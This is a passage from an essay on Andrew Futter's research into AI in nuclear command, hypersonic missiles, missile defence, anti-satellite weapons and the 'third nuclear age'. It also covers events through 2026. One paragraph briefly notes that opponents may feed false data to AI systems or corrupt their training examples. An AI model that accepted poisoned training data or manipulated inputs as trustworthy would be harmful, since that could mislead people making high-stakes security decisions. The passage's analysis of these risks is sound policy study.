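But a state may react to the fear that rivals can find its nuclear forces before any rival can actually do so. In a 2018 study that Futter cites, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave an early warning about this kind of problem. The World Economic Forum (2018) summarised the danger as less about killer robots than about computers leading people into devastating decisions. In a talk reported by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that leaders who doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack are more likely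 to automate their nuclear forces. One country's progress in tracking could therefore lead another to rely more on machines for its warning or launch procedures.

### Guidance, Poseidon and deepfakes

The third use of AI that Futter discusses is weapon guidance. Some cruise missiles already navigate by comparing the ground below with stored maps or images, and better software could help weapons respond to their surroundings after launch. Greater accuracy might let a state deter with fewer or smaller warheads, but Futter is more concerned that it would make non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces practical.

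He then discusses delivery vehicles that operate with little or no human control, using the example of Poseidon, also called Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo. Such a weapon could be stabilising in one respect, since it would get around missile defences and so help guarantee retaliation. But Futter warns that vehicles able to wait near their targets would be hard to command, and radio signals travel badly through seawater. CNAS (2020), a Washington think-tank, described the risk of a nuclear-armed drone losing its way and entering another country's waters. At that time, US intelligence reportedly expected Russia to field Poseidon by 2027.

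AI could also help defend nuclear networks against intruders, or help intruders stop missiles before launch. People could also use it to start or worsen a crisis with deepfakes, realistic but false recordings. Shanahan gives the example of fabricated audio or video of a senior leader. Futter mentions no benefit from deepfakes.

Futter expects opponents to try to counter all of these systems. They can jam or shoot down drones, feed false data to software, or corrupt the examples it learns from. He thinks AI will probably become more vulnerable to such tampering as it grows more sophisticated. That would make it easier for a state to hide its missiles, but riskier to rely on AI for warning of an attack.

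### A ban and a joint statement

Futter wants the European Union to work towards a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. He also wants experts to educate policymakers about AI, with private companies involved because they do much of the important work.

Futter admits that his proposed ban would need a very narrow definition. Any long-range missile steers itself after launch, so a broad ban on autonomy could cover weapons that states have had for decades. The AI chapter proposes banning "autonomous nuclear weapon systems", but his final recommendations mention only delivery systems. That wording would cover a torpedo like Poseidon but not a computer that could order ordinary missiles to launch, which is arguably more dangerous.

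Futter thought an agreement might be possible because, Poseidon aside, nuclear-armed states seemed determined to keep humans in control. Events have partly supported him. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting in Peru that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2026 follow-up to an article by the American analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, War on the Rocks calls this a valuable first step. Chatham House suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states, or having their leaders make similar promises separately.

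The statement is much weaker than a ban. It is not binding, does not include Russia, and concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the vehicles that carry them. The United States and China produced it, whereas Futter had looked to the European Union for leadership. Even general language has been hard to agree on. Shanahan notes that a draft American declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, but that the published version did not mention nuclear weapons.

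In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball complains that states have still not agreed on definitions, rules or ways of holding one another to account. He wants a binding commitment to human control and automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. These measures would be hard to verify, as would Futter's pledge on cyber attacks, because software can change after an inspector has left.

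The case for education has become stronger. Isabelle Williams wrote in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that the people building advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. Some of the contact Futter wanted has begun. Specialists from industry, government and universities met in February 2026 to discuss the subject, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

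### What has changed since 2021

Futter seems to have published little specifically on AI since 2023. He wrote the primer before large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came into wide use, so some of its technical assumptions need checking.

His claim that rule-based systems dominate probably still holds for the core of warning and launch, though secrecy makes it hard to be sure. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) also described the models then in use as rule-based, and newer learning systems as a different and larger challenge. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. He must have meant newer kinds of AI, and even then his view is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's plans, which he quotes in the same article.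 A year later Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI directly into nuclear command.

Lack of data is still a good reason to distrust AI in missile warning, but it no longer prevents people from using AI for related tasks. Language models are already trained, so an analyst can ask one about a foreign ship or a troop movement without first training it on nuclear data. Computing power, another limit Futter names, is a much weaker constraint than it was, but a system's output is still difficult to explain.

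Most recent writers therefore worry less about a machine that launches missiles than about AI in the systems that inform leaders. Shanahan warns that errors in intelligence or conventional military software could spread into nuclear decisions without leaders knowing that AI was involved. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. NTI (2025), which interviewed 32 experts, reports concern that having a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if technology undermines the information they receive.

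An incident in the spring of 2026 fits this concern. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle thinks this could have led to human extinction, which goes far beyond the known facts, since boarding a ship is many steps short of nuclear war. But the false report brought two nuclear powers closer to a clash without entering a nuclear system, and the promise that Biden and Xi made would not have prevented it.

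Williams wants governments to extend fail-safe reviews to AI. These are regular, independent examinations of whether nuclear systems could fail or lead to accidental or unauthorised use. She argues that earlier reviews assumed engineers could test a technology adequately and that it would behave largely as designed, and that both assumptions may fail for AI. A government can carry out such a review alone and without showing its secrets to a rival, which is a practical advantage over Futter's ban. The reviews would also have to cover ordinary intelligence software to catch cases like the Chinese ship.

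Accurate information may not be enough either. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike could end sooner, sparing American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small gap to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

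The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using nuclear weapons in some form rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. The experiment involved members of the public, not leaders, and did not test AI, but it suggests that whoever draws up a list of options can influence the choice, even if every fact on the list is correct. Kimball fears that commanders will receive such lists from algorithms. Futter's hopes for AI in decision support depend on better information and more time, neither of which would remove this effect.

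### Automated threats

Futter's case for a ban assumes that states are reluctant to give machines control over nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz have found a reason a state might want to do so. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. It becomes more believable if a computer will carry it out regardless of what the leader wants at the time.

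Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of parliament and the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the underlying study, includes a second experiment on about 1,060 members of the British public. For that experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a line saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override and the line could have exaggerated the effect.

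Survey answers are weak evidence of what a government would do in a war. To make a real threat, Russia would also have to convince NATO that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off, a problem the scenario leaves out. Any proof detailed enough to convince NATO might help it defeat the system. Russia would also face the risk of false alarms from its own system.

Even so, the finding seriously challenges Futter's optimism about a ban. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have already argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack. If automation makes threats more effective, the states most tempted to use it would also lose the most by signing a ban.

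## Non-nuclear strategic weapons and the third nuclear age

Hacking and AI belong to a larger group that Futter calls strategic non-nuclear weapons. These are systems without nuclear warheads that can threaten an opponent's nuclear forces or weaken its retaliation. The others are mainly accurate long-range missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. Futter developed the idea with Benjamin Zala, who studies great-power politics.

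### How a second strike could fail

Futter and Zala (2021), in *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, describe an attack that they expect nuclear-armed states to fear increasingly. The attacker finds the other side's launchers and destroys most of them with accurate conventional missiles. Interceptors then shoot down whatever the victim still fires. Attacking the victim's warning satellites could help, because a state that can't see the strike coming can't launch before it lands.

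An invented example shows how the steps build on one another. A state has 100 nuclear missiles with one warhead each. Its attacker can destroy 80% of the missiles that are still on the ground. The attacker also has 40 interceptors and fires them in pairs, so it can engage 20 warheads. Each pair has a 75% chance of stopping its warhead.

| Invented case | Missiles the victim fires | Warheads stopped | Warheads that land |
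|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors only, no first strike | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| First strike only, no interceptors | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both, but the victim sees the attack and fires half its missiles in time | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Both, and the victim gets no warning | 20 | 15 | 5 |

A missile defence that can stop 15 warheads makes little difference against a retaliatory strike of 100, but it would stop most of a strike of 20. Futter and Zala therefore argue that limits on missile defence mean little unless they also take account of the owner's offensive weapons, which could destroy much of an adversary's arsenal before it is launched.

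The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the strike destroyed 60% of the missiles instead of 80%, 25 warheads would land instead of five. If it destroyed 80% but the victim had 1,000 missiles, 185 would land. Even five warheads could destroy five cities, and the attacker would learn the true percentages only during the war.

Futter and Zala accept that a disarming strike with non-nuclear weapons alone is not yet feasible and may never be, but they think governments will act on the fear of one anyway. They quote Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, who recalled building forces to balance Soviet ones "that we believed might exist tomorrow". They also think a leader who would never start a nuclear war might be tempted by a conventional strike on nuclear forces, especially in a war that was already escalating. If an opponent suspected this, it might use nuclear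 weapons first. Small arsenals such as North Korea's are in the most danger.

### What the weapons can do

Hypersonic missiles get a lot of attention, but Futter played them down a little in his 2021 primer. They fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Some are gliders that a rocket carries up and releases, and others are cruise missiles with air-breathing engines. But many ballistic missiles already fly that fast, and some of their warheads can manoeuvre too. The American Minuteman III can exceed 15 times the speed of sound. Gliders also produce a lot of heat that infrared sensors can track, and they slow down as they descend, which may make them easier to shoot down near the target.

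The gliders fly a flatter, less predictable path than ballistic missiles, so ground radars may detect them later, which matters most to a state without warning satellites. Their accuracy adds to Futter's worry about non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, since destroying a small, hardened or mobile target used to require a large nuclear blast. The state under attack also couldn't tell whether an incoming glider carried a nuclear or conventional warhead, although Futter points out that ballistic missiles pose the same problem.

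Like the Poseidon torpedo, these missiles can also support deterrence by getting past American missile defences, which is apparently why Russia developed them.

Missile defences vary just as much. Futter sees no threat to the nuclear balance in systems such as Patriot, which protects a small area against short-range missiles. Defences for a whole country could threaten that balance, and the American Aegis system falls somewhere in between. A defender can try to hit a missile just after launch, when it is slow and easy to see, but usually only from close by. In space, the warhead travels at thousands of kilometres per hour, possibly among decoys. Near the ground, each target needs its own protection.

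The United States has placed Aegis interceptors in Europe to defend against missiles from the Middle East. Moscow worries about how the interceptors might be developed in future, and that their launchers could be adapted to fire offensive missiles. Futter doesn't expect technical reassurance to resolve these concerns.

Blinding a country's warning system is harder than the invented example suggests. China destroyed a satellite at 850 km in 2007, the United States one at 250 km in 2008, and India one at 282 km in 2019, but the satellites that watch for missile launches are about 35,800 km up. A rocket would take several hours to reach them, giving the victim plenty of warning. Jamming, lasers or hacking might work faster.

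The more likely danger is a misunderstanding like the one in the Pacific scenario. Armies rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, so an opponent has good reason to attack those satellites early in a conventional war. The victim might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. RAND Europe has been studying this kind of escalation in a possible war between NATO and Russia.

### An obstacle to disarmament, or a way there

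President Obama wanted to revive nuclear disarmament partly by relying more on advanced conventional weapons. In 2013 Futter and Zala argued in *Advanced US conventional weapons and nuclear disarmament* that this plan would defeat itself. If nuclear weapons disappeared, the country with the best conventional forces would gain the most. Each improvement in American missiles and defences widens that advantage and gives weaker rivals another reason to keep the nuclear weapons that offset it.

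Russia's behaviour at the time supports them. According to CSBA, a Washington defence think-tank, Moscow was unwilling to discuss further nuclear cuts unless the talks also covered missile defences and long-range precision weapons. In his 2022 paper for a peace organisation in Hiroshima, Futter adds that both Russia and China have explicitly linked their nuclear build-ups to these American systems. Such statements are somewhat weaker evidence of the two countries' motives than of their official positions. Futter warns, in a footnote about American procurement, that the justification for a weapon is not necessarily its cause.

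Futter and Zala later allowed for a happier outcome. Futter and Zala (2019), in *Emerging Non-Nuclear Technology and the Future of the Global Nuclear Order*, saw three pathways, one of which might lead to a world without nuclear weapons. By 2021 they had four:

- The major powers build up both nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. This is the most likely future.
- One country, probably the United States, gains a temporary lead and takes more risks. James Forrestal, US defense secretary when only America had the bomb, thought it could "assume certain risks otherwise unacceptable".
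- The powers agree to limit the new weapons. This is the least dangerous future.
- Non-nuclear weapons become effective enough to replace nuclear ones. This is the least likely.

Futter's research team likewise writes of "possible pathways towards nuclear disarmament" on its project website, The Third Nuclear Age. The Hiroshima paper explains how this might happen. Governments might come to prefer weapons they could use and let their nuclear forces shrink. They might lose confidence in nuclear missiles that an opponent could find and destroy. Countries without the bomb might decide not to build one, because a small new arsenal would be the easiest to eliminate.

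Tom Sauer, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, goes further in *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024). He argues that conventional missiles deter better than nuclear weapons because threats to use them are more believable. A government might fire an accurate conventional missile at a military target, but carrying out a nuclear threat could end civilisation. His best example is South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons and relies on precision missiles, along with American nuclear protection, to deter North Korea.

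Critics reply that weapons that are easier to use will lead to more wars. Sauer answers that major wars happen in a nuclear-armed world too, as in Ukraine, and that the destruction from conventional weapons would at least be limited. The second point is stronger. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the war there is weak evidence about whether nuclear weapons prevent wars between countries that both have them.

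The claims that these weapons obstruct disarmament and that they could lead to it are compatible because they apply to different distributions of power. The 2013 argument is about one country being far ahead, while Futter and Zala's fourth future requires that nobody be far ahead, so that rivals can deter one another without nuclear weapons. Getting from the first situation to the second would be difficult because the United States would have to let its competitors catch up, and Futter and Zala call a freeze for that purpose "extremely unlikely". Even then, parity among the great powers would not help Pakistan, which relies on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than India's.

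Sauer's conditions for disarmament partly answer this objection. He wants every nuclear-armed state to take part, with strict verification, limits on conventional weapons and better collective security. But he also advises EU countries to build up their conventional arsenals now. If Futter and Zala were right in 2013, doing that before Russia has agreed to anything would make Russia less willing to disarm.

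### The third nuclear age

Futter and Zala place these weapons in a larger story about nuclear history. As the Hiroshima paper tells it, the first nuclear age ran from 1945 to about 1990, when the main fear was a war between the superpowers. In the second, attention moved to nuclear terrorism and to "rogue states" such as North Korea. The third began gradually during the 2010s, and it has three drivers:

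- **Technology:** new weapons, many of them non-nuclear, can threaten nuclear forces.
- **Rivalry:** the United States, Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, India compete in a system where each one's choices affect the others.
- **Norms:** more people and governments reject the idea that nuclear deterrence is a legitimate way to keep order. In 2017, states without nuclear weapons agreed a treaty banning them, though no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

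In *Towards a Third Nuclear Age*, a short paper for the Valdai Discussion Club, Futter (2021) expected the ban treaty to deepen the split between nuclear and non-nuclear states without offering a workable way forward. He also worried that the public and politicians were losing interest in the subject. A year later he still doubted that the treaty would bring disarmament, but he thought the pressure behind it might shape the new age.

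Futter admits that the scheme of nuclear ages is contested and makes most sense from a Western point of view. *‘Intellectual Rearmament’ in the Third Nuclear Age*, a report from the British think-tank Policy Exchange, dates the third age from 2014, but Futter thinks any exact date is arbitrary.

One objection to dividing history this way is that it hides continuity, since the Russian and American arsenals did not go away in the 1990s and the spread of nuclear weapons did not start then. Futter agrees, but replies that an "age" describes which danger people put first. He and Zala add that such beliefs affect policy, and that American strategists who believed in a second age pressed for missile defences against rogue states and for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet defences since 1972. In their account, Russia and China never fully accepted the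 new priorities and saw weapons that might be used against them.

This is a good defence of the idea, but it makes the claim more modest. If an age is a shared belief about danger, announcing a new one doesn't show that the danger has changed. Announcing one could also do harm, because if talk of a second age helped to justify the weapons that Futter and Zala now worry about, governments could use talk of a third to justify more.

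Another objection is that Futter overrates technology. He insists that the trends are political, which answers the charge of determinism, although the Hiroshima paper still puts technology "at the heart" of the change. His own team apparently had some debate about this. Cameron Hunter, one of its members, published a paper called "The rupture talk of 'emerging tech' versus nuclear deterrence".

A sceptic could also say that the rise of China and the revival of Russian ambitions explain most of what Futter describes. Futter has largely come to agree. In 2021 he and Zala expected non-nuclear weapons to play "the defining role" in the new age. A year later he treated great-power competition as a driver alongside technology, and *The return of nuclear great power politics* (Futter and Zala, 2024) made it the main subject. The change improves the argument but makes the third age less distinctive,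 because great-power rivalry was also the main feature of the first.

### What the research project found

The European Research Council funded this work from August 2020 to July 2025 with a grant of €1,642,826. Futter's team planned interviews, archival research, a war game and regional workshops, covering the Euro-Atlantic area, South Asia, Northeast Asia and the Middle East.

The project moved in the same direction as Futter's own thinking. According to *Towards a Third Nuclear Age*, a page in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the team expanded its study of weapons to include geopolitics, norms, nuclear energy and more countries of the Global South. The main early finding was that countries experience nuclear politics very differently and follow different "pathways to security". This finding is a fair correction to a field dominated by Western writers, but it is very general.

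The war game could have been the best test of Futter's fears about escalation, but CORDIS's account stops in March 2023 and gives no results from it. The Third Nuclear Age's *Simulations* page describes only the purpose of such games, which is to see how people might use these weapons and what would follow in different places. The claims about escalation therefore still rest on reasoning and historical analogy.

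The team also planned three books: one by several members, a collection from a September 2023 conference, and a concluding study by Futter alone, due for completion in 2025. *The Global Third Nuclear Age* appears to be the first of these.

### Restraint or transformation

Futter sees two ways to make the third nuclear age safer. The cautious one is restraint, in which the major powers keep nuclear deterrence but limit the weapons that upset it. The radical one is transformation, in which non-nuclear weapons and moral pressure together make nuclear weapons obsolete. In the Hiroshima paper he declines to choose between them, though he and Zala had favoured restraint the year before. The two conflict in practice, because transformation depends partly on states developing the weapons that restraint would limit.

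Most of his concrete proposals are forms of restraint. He wanted Russia and the United States to bring hypersonic missiles under New START, the 2010 treaty that capped their long-range nuclear forces, and under any later agreement. He also wanted states to keep nuclear and conventional versions apart, and perhaps agree to keep all hypersonic missiles out of Europe. He suggested a new missile defence treaty with more members than the old one, but knew this would be politically difficult. As a smaller step, NATO could design its defences around specific threats and share data with Russia. In space, he proposed a halt to anti-satellite tests, a possible ban on missiles that fly straight up to hit satellites, and an agreement not to attack satellites that warn of nuclear launches.

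The space proposals have had the most success. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and the UN General Assembly later urged other countries to do the same. Both measures cover only testing, so countries can still keep the weapons.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place. Futter had foreseen this risk in both the Valdai and Hiroshima papers. The treaty was the obvious place to add limits on hypersonic missiles, and he had hoped to build on its inspections and data exchanges. When Russia suspended the treaty, it mainly blamed Western support for Ukraine. That fits the view that political rivalry matters more than technology, so the treaty's end doesn't prove Futter's point about technology.

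American missile defence policy has gone against Futter's advice. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national shield, later named Golden Dome, against attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Earlier administrations had told Russia and China that national defences were meant for smaller threats such as North Korea. The order also called for interceptors in space and for ways to stop missiles before launch. By Futter's reasoning, Russia and China will plan for an effective shield, even though technical obstacles could keep Golden Dome from working well against a large attack and its plans may change. Interceptors in orbit would also complicate his proposals for space, because hitting a missile and hitting a satellite in low orbit require similar techniques.
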